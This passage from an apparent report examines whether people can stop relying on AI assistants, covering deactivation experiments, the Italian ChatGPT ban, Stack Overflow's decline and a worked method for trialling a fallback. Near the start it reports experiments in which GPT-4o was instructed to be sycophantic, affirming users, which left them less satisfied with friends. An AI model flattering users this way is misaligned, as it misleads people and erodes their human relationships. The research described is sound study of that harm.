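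An assistant may also change what people expect from the friends they still have. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five experiments with 3,075 Americans. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to be sycophantic in some conversations, affirming whatever the user thought, and to stay neutral in others. They first asked people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, and people wanted understanding and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet when a second group discussed a real problem with the sycophantic version, they rated it higher than the neutral one on understanding and recognition, and no higher on information.

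In the third experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with one version and then predicted how the same conversation would go with a friend, partner or relative they had chosen. Those who had used the agreeable version expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

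The fourth was a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some held twelve conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of the AI, and a control group had none. At the end, the agreeable group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to the people closest to them. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. Their lower satisfaction seems to have come partly from comparing the people in their lives with the AI, since they felt almost as well understood by the AI. In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one.

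After three weeks, the participants still had all their friends but thought slightly less of talking to them. Ibrahim and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, so their result reflects the effect of agreeableness rather than of using an assistant at all. They also chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, and their assistant forgot each conversation when it ended. Longer use with memory might have a larger effect, or the effect might level off.

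Zhang, Zhao and colleagues followed people for longer but with a weaker design in *Living with AI Companions* (2026). They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they used them for company, and how much they confided in them. People who scored high on any of these at the start tended to score high a year later, when high scores were associated with lower well-being. Early use did not predict lower well-being once the researchers accounted for later use.

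Time spent with other people in person accounted for most of the link. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with others, and each additional standard deviation of that time was associated with about 0.14 of a standard deviation more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a drop in well-being of about 0.02 of a standard deviation by that route, too small to notice in a single person. The direction is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't rule out that lonely people turned to chatbots more. In addition, 63% of the original group did not return, and those who did had, on average, used chatbots less intensively and been less happy at the start.

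Their other argument doesn't depend on these numbers. When someone spends their evenings with an AI companion, their friends and family lose company too. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this effect, but if it happens, one person's reliance can leave another with fewer people to turn to, even if the second person has never used an assistant.

### Staff, and the pace that others expect

Companies can replace the staff a user would have turned to, but the evidence on this so far is mostly anecdotal. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna is only one firm, and it resumed hiring while it still had the expertise to run a call centre. It is conjecture that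 many other services will cut their staff and find it harder to rebuild.

Employers and customers can make it impossible for a person to stop using AI, even if her fallback is unchanged, by raising the minimum she has to achieve. Suppose every other guesthouse on the coast now answers in perfect German within the hour, and guests come to expect it. The minimum the owner needs might rise from 8 to 11. Her fallback is still worth 10 and her exit cost is still 240, so the exit cost does not reflect that she would now lose too many bookings to stay open if she stopped. An employee is in the same position if her manager sets deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses AI. Some employers do press their staff to use it, but it is conjecture that they have raised the required pace so far that a competent person without AI would lose the job.

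### The shrinking of a shared resource

The best-documented loss is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions and anyone can read the answers. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | 109,120 |
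| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Two years after the launch, researchers were still arguing about much smaller changes. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that visits and questions had fallen on Stack Overflow, a decline that now looks like the start of a collapse, but they found no fall in Reddit's communities for programmers. They suggested that Reddit is protected because people go there partly for each other's company.

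AI assistants did not cause all of the decline. The count had already nearly halved between 2014 and ChatGPT's launch, and Techzine reports that many users blame moderators' hostility to newcomers. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) describes AI as accelerating the decline, which seems about right for the years up to 2024. Hostile moderation seems unlikely to account for the 99% fall since the launch.

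Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified a sample of Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The total shrank over the same period. If the same shares held across the site, basic questions fell from roughly 36,500 a month to about 280, and advanced ones from roughly 16,400 to about 2,240. The share of advanced questions rose only because their number fell more slowly.

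Stack Overflow's old questions and answers are still online, about 24 million and 36 million of them according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the site's head of community argues that this knowledge has not vanished and that people now reach it in a different way. A programmer working with software from 2019 could stop using an assistant tomorrow and look things up as before. But a programmer using a tool released this spring may find no answer to look up and few people left to write one.

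Other communities have held up better. Ibrahim (a different Ibrahim) and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on law or money for example, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% relative to the others, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero, and found apparent effects as large as those in earlier studies. Communities grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, and without the right comparison group, researchers can easily attribute those changes to it. Their main analysis period ends in May 2023, though, when few people were in the habit of asking an assistant first.

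### How everyone's exit can close while each person's stays open

The tourist office shows how reliance that each person could reverse becomes irreversible for everyone. Suppose thirty small businesses each pay 25 euros a month for the German desk, which costs 500 euros a month to run.

1. One business starts using an assistant and cancels. The other 29 keep the desk open, so it could come back tomorrow.
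2. Nine more do the same, for equally good reasons. The remaining 20 bring in exactly 500, and all ten leavers can still go back. Anyone who asked them whether they could stop using the assistant would get an honest yes.
3. An eleventh cancels. Income falls to 475, and the office closes the desk.
4. None of the eleven can now go back, and the 19 businesses that never used an assistant have lost their clerk too.
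5. To reopen the desk, twenty businesses have to want it at the same time, and someone has to find a clerk. A business that wants it back on its own faces a bill of 500, not 25.

Nobody chose to close the desk. Until the eleventh cancellation, the businesses that stayed were paying to keep it open, so those that had left could still return and had no reason to notice that this depended on the others. The usual test misses this because it is applied to one person at a time, as if everyone else will carry on as before.

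The thirty could instead each pay about 16.70 a month, or 200 a year, to keep the desk open whether or not they use it. Given the guesthouse owner's one-in-ten chance of losing all use of an assistant for a year, 200 is worth paying if a year without either assistant or desk would cost her more than 2,000, as losing the guesthouse surely would. But she would do even better if the other 29 paid and she didn't, and each of them can reason the same way.

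A service desk that is still open may also have too little capacity. For example, its clerk may have time for twenty regular customers but not for ten more who arrive at once when every AI assistant fails. Studies that block AI don't reveal this problem. Some participants have turned to other people for help, but those people weren't busy helping anyone else, because everyone outside the study still had an assistant.

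*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is about civilisation-wide catastrophe, but its distinction between "a nominal right to withdraw" and delegation that people can reverse in practice also fits the tourist office. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that individually reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions people would need to change course. Their paper is conceptual and offers no data on how often this happens.

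Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dependence alone doesn't show that a loss is irreversible, and that whoever claims it is has to explain why people could not rebuild what they lost. Thirty businesses in one small town could probably get their clerk back within a few months if they wanted to, but a country that had trained no interpreters for twenty years would need much longer.

They add that a fallback has to be independent of the failure it is meant to cover. If the clerk at the tourist office now translates with the same assistant, the office can't help with translation when the assistant breaks down. To check a real case, someone has to call the fallback and find out whether it still takes customers, when the user last used it, whether it relies on AI itself, and whether it could cope if the user's neighbours all turned up in the same week.

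### What the law guarantees

European law already includes versions of the exit and reversibility tests. Article 7(2) of the EU's AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the Act's "high-risk" list, which covers areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. One criterion is how far people depend on an AI system's outcome because, for practical or legal reasons, they can't reasonably opt out of it. Because practical reasons count, a legal right to refuse is not a sufficient defence if people can't realistically use it. Another criterion is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, and the Commission may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

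The criteria still fit the guesthouse owner badly. They concern outcomes that affect people, such as a bank's automated refusal of a loan, not a person's reliance on a tool she chose. They also bind the Commission when it revises a list, and give her no rights. The Act has been in force since August 2024. An amending law postponed its duties on makers and users of high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

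Some current rules guarantee access to a person or an older method. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or consent to make a fully automated decision with serious effects on someone must let that person bring in a human and contest the decision. Since June 2026, an EU directive has required member states to give people who buy financial services remotely the right to ask for a person when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. EU rules also make digital identity wallets (apps for proving who you are) voluntary, forbid disadvantaging people who don't use them, and require existing ways of proving identity to remain available. In 2023, Geneva's voters added a right to a life offline to the canton's constitution. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) included a principle on human alternatives and fallback, but it never had legal force.

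These rules require an organisation to keep its own human or offline route open. They don't require a tourist office to keep a German-speaking clerk, and no law could require a neighbour to stay in town. Even where the rules apply, a right to speak to a person helps little if the company employs only one person to answer and the queue is three hours long.

### Few people keep a horse

One objection is that people have always let old alternatives lapse. Hardly anyone who drives to work keeps a horse as a backup, and nobody calls drivers trapped. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes the general point that people already depend on pilots, translators, judges and farmers, and on infrastructure they barely understand. If the owner fails the test because her town has lost its German clerk, drivers should have failed it when the stables closed. The objection shows that the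 test can't require every fallback to survive, because fallbacks cost money and the thirty businesses may have better uses for 500 euros a month.

It matters who controls the replacement and whether it can fail. If a car manufacturer goes bankrupt, drivers still have their cars, and independent garages can usually repair them. An assistant that runs on a company's computers stops working when the company withdraws it. A model that ran on the guesthouse owner's own computer would be much more like the car.

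The risk that a replacement will fail matters most where failure would be serious. Most households have given up oil lamps, but hospitals keep generators in case the power fails. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* similarly argues that a hospital or court can delegate to AI and keep its human capacity if it maintains that capacity as part of the system. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) calls acceptable dependence "governable", meaning that people can observe it, that it suits the person's role, and that it leaves intact the abilities the role still needs. The paper does not settle which abilities those are. A guesthouse can probably stop maintaining its German if it could fill its rooms with English-speaking guests, while a hospital that treats German tourists should keep an interpreter's phone number.

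The comparison with horses works worst for friends and family. People used horses mainly to get to town, and cars do that better. Someone may call a sister for advice, and an assistant may give better advice, but the sister also loses something when the calls stop.

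## Trying it: what happens when people stop

The guesthouse owner can call the tourist office and ask whether the clerk still speaks German. But she can only learn how she would manage with a dictionary on a Monday in August, with nine enquiries waiting, by doing without the assistant for a while.

### Why asking people isn't enough

It would be cheaper just to ask her, but people predict this badly, and in both directions. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, had ten frequent users work without AI for four days and found that they often underestimated how long their tasks would take. Some programmers in Italy seem to have made the opposite mistake. When ChatGPT became unavailable there in the spring of 2023, they complained online of losing "an essential part" of their daily routine. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity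 Effects of Generative AI*, examined public records of Italian programmers' work over the next four working days and found no overall change in how much they produced. (The people who complained may not have been typical.)

Anyone who answers "could you stop?" is estimating how well a fallback would work, and they may not have used it for years. The guesthouse owner would be judging her German from memory, and she remembers it from when it was better. Trying to work without the assistant would show how well she manages now, though only for one task and one stretch of time.

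### Two weeks without an assistant

In a deactivation experiment, researchers assign some users of a technology to go without it for a set time and compare them with users who carry on. Earlier experiments did this with Facebook and Instagram. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did it with AI assistants between May and July 2026. Participants were Americans recruited on Prolific who had used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. They also had to browse with Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 7,900 people screened, 1,250 met these conditions and 625 took part.

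Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned participants to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They had the comparison group stop for a day so that fewer of its members would drop out or adjust their answers to suit the researchers. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages from any device. The researchers would not know if someone used a different assistant on a phone unless that person admitted it.

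| | 14 days without AI | One day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Payment for stopping | $80 | $5.71 |
| Completed the final survey | 263 (85.9%) | 237 (74.3%) |
| Completed it and kept to the rules | 214 | 217 |
| The same, as a share of those assigned | 70% | 68% |

Everyone could also earn $22.25 for answering the surveys. The 70% is the closest available figure to a pass rate for stopping, and it is probably a little low. Of the 92 people who didn't succeed, 43 left before the final survey, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI, and 49 broke the rules, which took only a single message. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group, which would be surprising if two weeks without AI were unbearable. The most likely reason is money, since the one-day group had only $5.71 at stake.

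Over the fortnight, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. That would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The 14-day group also had more contact with people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). In daily reports, the gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened over time. The groups did not differ significantly in working time, mood or general well-being.

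The 14-day group described in their own words how their social lives had changed. An improvement was mentioned in 41.5% of the answers and little or no change in 42.3%, while 8.8% were negative or mixed. In 7.7% of answers, people said they had turned to someone else for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking a relative for a recipe.

Zhao and colleagues studied whether AI use displaces time with other people, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether people could manage without AI. The steady mood scores suggest that stopping did not distress most participants much, though an average can hide a few who were miserable. The result for working time is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers asked how long people worked, not how much they got done, and someone can work the usual eight hours and finish half as much.

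Two weeks after the trial ended, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had stopped for 14 days were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in charge of their own lives, by 0.18 each, although neither difference had been significant when the trial ended. They reported using AI less than the others did, but in the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. People may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or the records may have covered too few people to reveal a modest change.

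The benefit was greater for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time they spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. If so, anyone assessing a person's reliance on AI should ask when it began as well as how many hours a day it takes up. But people chose when to sign up, so those who signed up early may differ in other ways.

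The effects are small, below the 0.3 standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues had planned their sample to detect. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers about loneliness. OpenAI helped to pay the participants but, according to the paper, had no say in the design or analysis. The biggest limitation for the exit test is that the study excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and those are the people the test is most meant to identify.

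Researchers elsewhere are having trouble recruiting people to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, began a new experiment on programmers' productivity in August 2025. It reported the following February that significantly more programmers were declining to take part because they did not wish to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably explains some of the refusals. The refusals also don't show that these programmers are unable to work without AI.

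### Four working days in South Korea

Oh and colleagues studied far fewer people but looked closely at their work. They recruited eleven people in South Korea who used AI often and scored as dependent on it, then excluded one for not following the rules. The remaining ten included students, a junior developer, a DJ, a content creator and an English teacher. They avoided AI for four consecutive working days, using blocking software if they needed it. Whenever they felt the urge to use AI, they wrote in a diary what they had wanted to ask and how they would manage instead. The researchers collected 200 entries and then interviewed the participants, who each received about $48.

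Participants did much of their work differently or left it undone. One graduate student put tasks off until the study was over, and sent her professor emails in imperfect English that she would normally have asked ChatGPT to revise. An undergraduate gave up organising information she would normally have handed to the AI. The DJ began looking up some equipment but decided it was taking too long to be worthwhile. The English teacher was nervous about how long it took to find materials, and rearranged her schedule or worked overtime.

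Participants were also reluctant to ask other people. One feared looking like a "finger princess" or "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily have looked up. Two who did ask found the human help better than the AI's.

They also liked some of what came back. They understood their work better because they had followed each step of the reasoning, and they felt the results were their own. Having time for fewer tasks made them decide which ones mattered. The graduate student concluded that she was a researcher and not a developer, so learning to write code without help was not worth her effort. She reached this reflective endorsement of her reliance only after four days without the tool.

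All ten thought AI had held back their skills. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". They also felt they had little choice but to use it. One student's professor had told him to use AI to get his paperwork over with, and another participant thought the only people losing out were those who avoided it. Oh and colleagues therefore interpreted the disruption as a sign that work has been reorganised around AI, not as personal failure. Stopping was hard for these participants partly because the minimum expected of them had gone up.

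The study had ten volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't show how common any of this is. It also has the selection problem that METR ran into. The undergraduate said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had fallen in those four days, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

### Italy in 2023, and the days when ChatGPT went down

Some people have had to stop using an AI assistant involuntarily. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Researchers could follow the effects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, without the bias of studying only people who agreed to stop. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so hardly anyone had had time to lose a skill by relying on it, and the results are a poor guide to what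 would happen now.

Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian GitHub users with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all, over four working days before the ban and four after. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italians closed fewer "issues", which are reported bugs or requests. Less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT at the time gave beginners faulty code that they were slow to spot.

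Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same ban. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and measured each user's weekly output. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its old level afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

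Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether someone did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues recorded how much someone did in a week. The two teams also defined beginners differently. Study length can't fully explain the difference in their results, because Bonabi and colleagues found their largest weekly fall, 7.9%, in the first week of the ban. Neither team observed a complete stop in AI use, because Italian searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, jumped after the ban, and GitHub's own coding assistant kept working. The Italian ban offers some support both for the claim that beginners depend on AI and for the claim that they are better off without it, but it is probably weak evidence for either.

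Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the stocks of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban. This gap reflects what investors feared as much as what the firms lost.

ChatGPT outages have been shorter and more frequent trials. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading declined significantly during outages, especially in companies that had just published news. Singapore Management University, where Cheng works, puts the fall at roughly 6% on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages between February and August 2023. Some investors were evidently using ChatGPT to digest the news. An outage shows whether people have another method ready, but not whether they could manage for a month, since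 people who expect the service back within hours will often just wait.

### What people would charge to stop

A cheaper way to estimate exit cost is to ask people how much someone would have to pay them to go without AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked this of American users in July 2025 and March 2026. Each person considered a single offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month starting the next morning. Because the offer covered every tool, the answers concern stopping and not switching. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

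probability of accepting p dollars = Λ(α + β ln p)

Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Half of users accept when α + β ln p = 0, so the median price for stopping for a month is exp(−α/β). This was about $11 in 2026, up from about $3 in 2025. The mean, which is the area under the refusal curve up to $500, rose from $98 to $124.50. Twelve percent of users refused even $500.

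Those refusals suggest how many people Zhao and colleagues left out. Their $40 a week comes to about $173 a month. In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis reports an earlier survey in which 27.5% of users would rather keep AI than take $150, and 12.2% would rather keep it than take $400. On those figures, the entry condition may have shut out about a quarter of ordinary users, and perhaps more of the daily users whom Zhao and colleagues wanted. The offers in these surveys of AI users were hypothetical. When Collis and his co-workers made real offers in research on Facebook, the valuations were 3.5 times as high as the hypothetical ones.

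Economists use these prices to measure how much good a product does. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson put the benefit to Americans in 2024 at roughly $97 billion. But the prices also include dependence, and the survey can't separate it from benefit. Suppose each of the four invented guesthouse owners asked for exactly enough to compensate her for a month without the assistant. The one with the better assistant would ask for 40, mostly for the benefit she would lose. The one whose assistant is poor and whose fallback has nearly gone would ask for only 8, although she is in the worst position.

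A rise in prices over time is ambiguous too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the increase since 2025 to better models, which probably explain most of it, but prices would also rise if people were losing the ability to do without AI.

People who used AI regularly had a median price $36.90 a month above that of infrequent users, by far the largest difference that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. That too could mean that regular users get more out of it, or that they have less to go back to. Finding out which requires looking at what they would go back to.

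### Running a trial

One person or a small team can run a trial with a notebook and a calendar. Suppose the guesthouse owner wants to know whether she could answer her German guests without AI.

1. She picks one task and commits to doing every instance of it. Otherwise she will save the difficult letters for later. A programmer who took part in an earlier METR trial admits in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.
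2. She picks a length that covers a normal cycle of the work, including a busy spell. Two weeks is a sensible minimum for letters. An accountant would need to include the end of a month.
3. She names her fallback, here a dictionary and her own German, and makes sure that it contains no AI. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so some of Oh's participants installed software to hide them.
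4. For the two weeks before the trial, she records how long the letters take with the assistant. Without that figure she has nothing to compare.
5. During the trial she notes the time each letter takes and her stress from 1 to 5, as Oh's participants did. She also lists everything she postpones, drops or does to a lower standard. At the end, a German-speaking friend grades ten letters from each fortnight without knowing which are which.
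6. Before she starts, she writes down what would count as failing. It should follow from the least she can manage on, and not from how well she does with the assistant.

She decides that she can spare five extra hours a fortnight in high season, and that needing more would count as failing. (These figures are invented too.) With the assistant, 40 enquiries take her 4 minutes each, or 160 minutes. Without it, she answers 34 at 12 minutes each, or 408 minutes, and leaves six until the trial is over. She seems to pass, with 248 extra minutes, a little over four hours. But the six she postponed would have taken another 72 minutes, which brings the extra time to 320 minutes, or 5 hours 20, so she fails.

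Bookings are a worse measure, at least for a business this small. If 18 of 40 enquiries led to bookings with the assistant and 15 of 40 without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

In a workplace, the team can list its coming tasks and toss a coin to decide which ones to do without AI. The list has to come before the coin toss, or people will leave off the tasks they dread doing without AI. Staff should be able to refuse, and the results should not count in anyone's appraisal, or people will secretly use AI on their phones. If managers keep deadlines that assume AI, they will learn whether staff can meet those deadlines without it, which may be useful, but not whether staff can still do the job. A colleague who helps by asking an AI assistant also spoils the test.

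### When a trial is unsafe

Nobody should run this kind of trial where a failure would hurt someone. A blind man who relies on an assistant to read medicine labels should not stop using it to see whether he can manage without it. A clinic that uses one to translate for patients shouldn't either, unless an interpreter is standing by. In such cases the user can test the fallback while the assistant keeps running. The clinic, for example, could have an interpreter translate one appointment alongside the assistant and then compare the two translations.

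Stopping needs more care when the risk is distress rather than lost time. Someone who turns to an assistant when they feel suicidal, or who has nobody else to talk to, should not stop abruptly. Some people have been very distressed by losing an AI companion they did not choose to give up, and although a planned pause is gentler, it may take away the same support. It is safer to start with one evening without the assistant, tell a friend or a doctor, and agree in advance on when to resume. Oh and colleagues told participants that they could quit at any time, and the same should apply to any trial. Anyone who quits should record that as a result, along with what was happening at the time.

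This kind of trial requires the person's agreement. A parent or employer who takes the assistant away without it will learn how the person reacts to confiscation, and may mistake anger for dependence.

### What two weeks can't show

A trial measures the fallback as it is today, not how much or how fast it has declined. The guesthouse owner's fallback has fallen from 15 points a month to 10 in three years, and 2 of the 5 points lost came from letting her German slide. If she keeps losing German at the same rate, her fallback will drop to 8, the least she can manage on, in another three years. She could pass a trial this summer and the next two and still be on the way to failing. To notice the decline, she would need to repeat the trial each year and keep the results, or compare her letters with some from before she had the assistant. The graduate student who decided that coding was not worth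 learning may be right about her career, but a four-day trial could not show her how much coding she would have forgotten by the age of forty.

A trial involving one person also does not show what would happen if everyone stopped at once, because the clerks and colleagues she turns to would be busy with everyone else.

The hardest thing to judge is whether a bad result comes from a difficult first week or a lasting inability. The evidence doesn't establish a reliable rule for how long the difficulty lasts. In Zhao's experiment, the social benefits were still growing after two weeks. Bonabi and colleagues found that output in Italy was down 7.9% in the first week of the ban and 7.4% in the fourth, with little change in between.

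Daily records are more useful than an average. Two people can both report an average stress of 3 out of 5, one because it fell from 5 to 1 and the other because it never changed. The person whose stress fell is probably adjusting. The other should continue for longer if it is safe, and so should the guesthouse owner who takes 12 minutes to write a letter. If a letter takes her 8 minutes by the end of a month, she was out of practice. If it still takes 12, that probably reflects her current German, and more weeks of writing alone may not bring back the rest.

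## Signs that a user can no longer leave

A trial period without the assistant is most dangerous for the people whose ability to stop using it is most in doubt. Assessors therefore have to rely on what these people already write and do, and on what happened to other users when a company withdrew an assistant without asking them.

### What conversations reveal

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 1,499,397 conversations that members of the public had with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They mainly asked whether an assistant can lead people into false beliefs, or into judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They treated reliance as a condition that may make this more likely, and rated it on four levels.

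| Level | What the conversation suggests |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant is one tool among many, and the user functions normally without it |
| Mild | The user checks it out of habit or feels uneasy without it, but still copes |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without it, feels distress when it is unavailable, and takes many problems to it |
| Severe | The user cannot function without it, and other support has collapsed |

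This is nearly the exit test in the form of a scale. But it combines how well someone copes, how upset they get and whether they have anyone else to turn to, and these can vary independently. For example, a widower with attentive daughters may still be distraught whenever his companion app is offline.

No researcher read the conversations, to protect privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233. Anthropic estimates that reliance was severe in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, moderate in 1 in 450 to 1 in 500, and mild in about 1 in 150.

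To validate Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the same seven scales, including reliance. Across the 350 ratings, the person and Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answered "mild" would also come within one level unless the person chose "severe".

The sample also included extra cases that looked severe, so it can't be used to estimate how often Opus wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. Severe cases are so rare that if Opus made this error in only 1 of every 5,000 ordinary conversations, half of its severe ratings would be wrong. The method probably misses some severe cases too. When Sharma and colleagues tested the first filter, it discarded about 9% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance or a related risk, such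 as emotional attachment.

The filter also makes dependence at work hard to detect. The chats of the Korean undergraduate who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT would probably have looked like technical requests, which Haiku would have discarded at the first stage.

### Compulsive return and refused help

In one group of severe conversations, which ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges, users asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. They described therapy as useless or their family as unhelpful, worried about reaching the message limit, and came back after announcing that they would act on their own. (The phrases that Sharma and colleagues print are illustrations written by a model, not users' exact words.)

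Most of the people in the 3,850 moderate and severe conversations still had some human support, with gaps. That support had collapsed in about a quarter of the conversations and was plentiful in a smaller share. Another severe group was in acute crisis and refused every suggestion to call a helpline or another person. Help was available to them, so an assessor who checks only whether help exists would miss their refusal to use it.

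The closest thing in these conversations to a failed attempt to stop is repeatedly seeking reassurance. People asked the same question in new words, promised that it was the last time, and asked again. Many recognised that this was compulsive. Anxious people also do this with doctors and relatives, so the cause may be their anxiety rather than the assistant.

Distress about message limits is harder to interpret. A limit forces a short exit, since the assistant stops answering for some hours, but the distress could come from someone in a panic or from a subscriber halfway through a spreadsheet. Knowing what the person did in those hours would help, but the transcript doesn't record it. Calm isn't conclusive either. One participant in the Korean study by Oh and colleagues would rather switch from ChatGPT to Grok than ask another person, and someone like that could stay calm through every message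 limit without ever taking a break from AI.

### What one transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues could not link conversations from the same user. Their rates are therefore shares of conversations, and the share of users affected could be much higher or lower. If the average user has 5 conversations a week (an invented figure, like the others here) and 1 in 2,500 conversations is severe, that makes 0.002 severe conversations per user per week.

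- If each severely reliant person has 50 conversations a week and half of them show it, that is 25 severe conversations each, and such people are 0.002 ÷ 25, or 1 user in 12,500.
- If each has only 5 a week and one in ten shows it, that is 0.5 each, and they are 0.002 ÷ 0.5, or 1 user in 250.

Both guesses are plausible, and they differ by a factor of fifty.

A transcript also contains only what the user thought worth typing. Three years of the guesthouse owner's letters to German guests would show no sign of distress, and Opus would rate each one "none", although her fallback has been deteriorating the whole time. Someone who types "I can't live without you" may be thanking the assistant for a recipe. People who have successfully stopped using the assistant no longer produce transcripts, so they are missing from the data.

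### Asking people about their dependence

Questionnaires can cover what transcripts leave out. In one of the best known, LLM-D12, people rate twelve statements about the assistant they use most, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six statements concern practical reliance and six concern emotional reliance. Researchers first validated the questionnaire in Britain. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) lists the English statements alongside the Turkish translation.

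Only two of the twelve statements are directly about how it feels to be without the assistant: "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" and a similar one about unease. None covers whether the person has tried to cut down. One describes turning to the assistant for decisions "even when I can make them myself with some effort", so strongly agreeing with it raises a person's dependence score even though it implies that they could manage alone.

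Coşkun Aslan and colleagues tested their version on 387 Turkish adults, nearly all university-educated and two-thirds of them students. The answers fell into the two expected groups, practical and emotional, after the researchers dropped a reverse-worded statement about using the assistant "solely as a tool". Answers within each group were consistent, with reliability scores of 0.83 and 0.88 out of 1. When 55 people answered again a week later, their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.70, so the first accounted for about half of the variation in the second. That is adequate for comparing groups of people but rather imprecise for judging one person.

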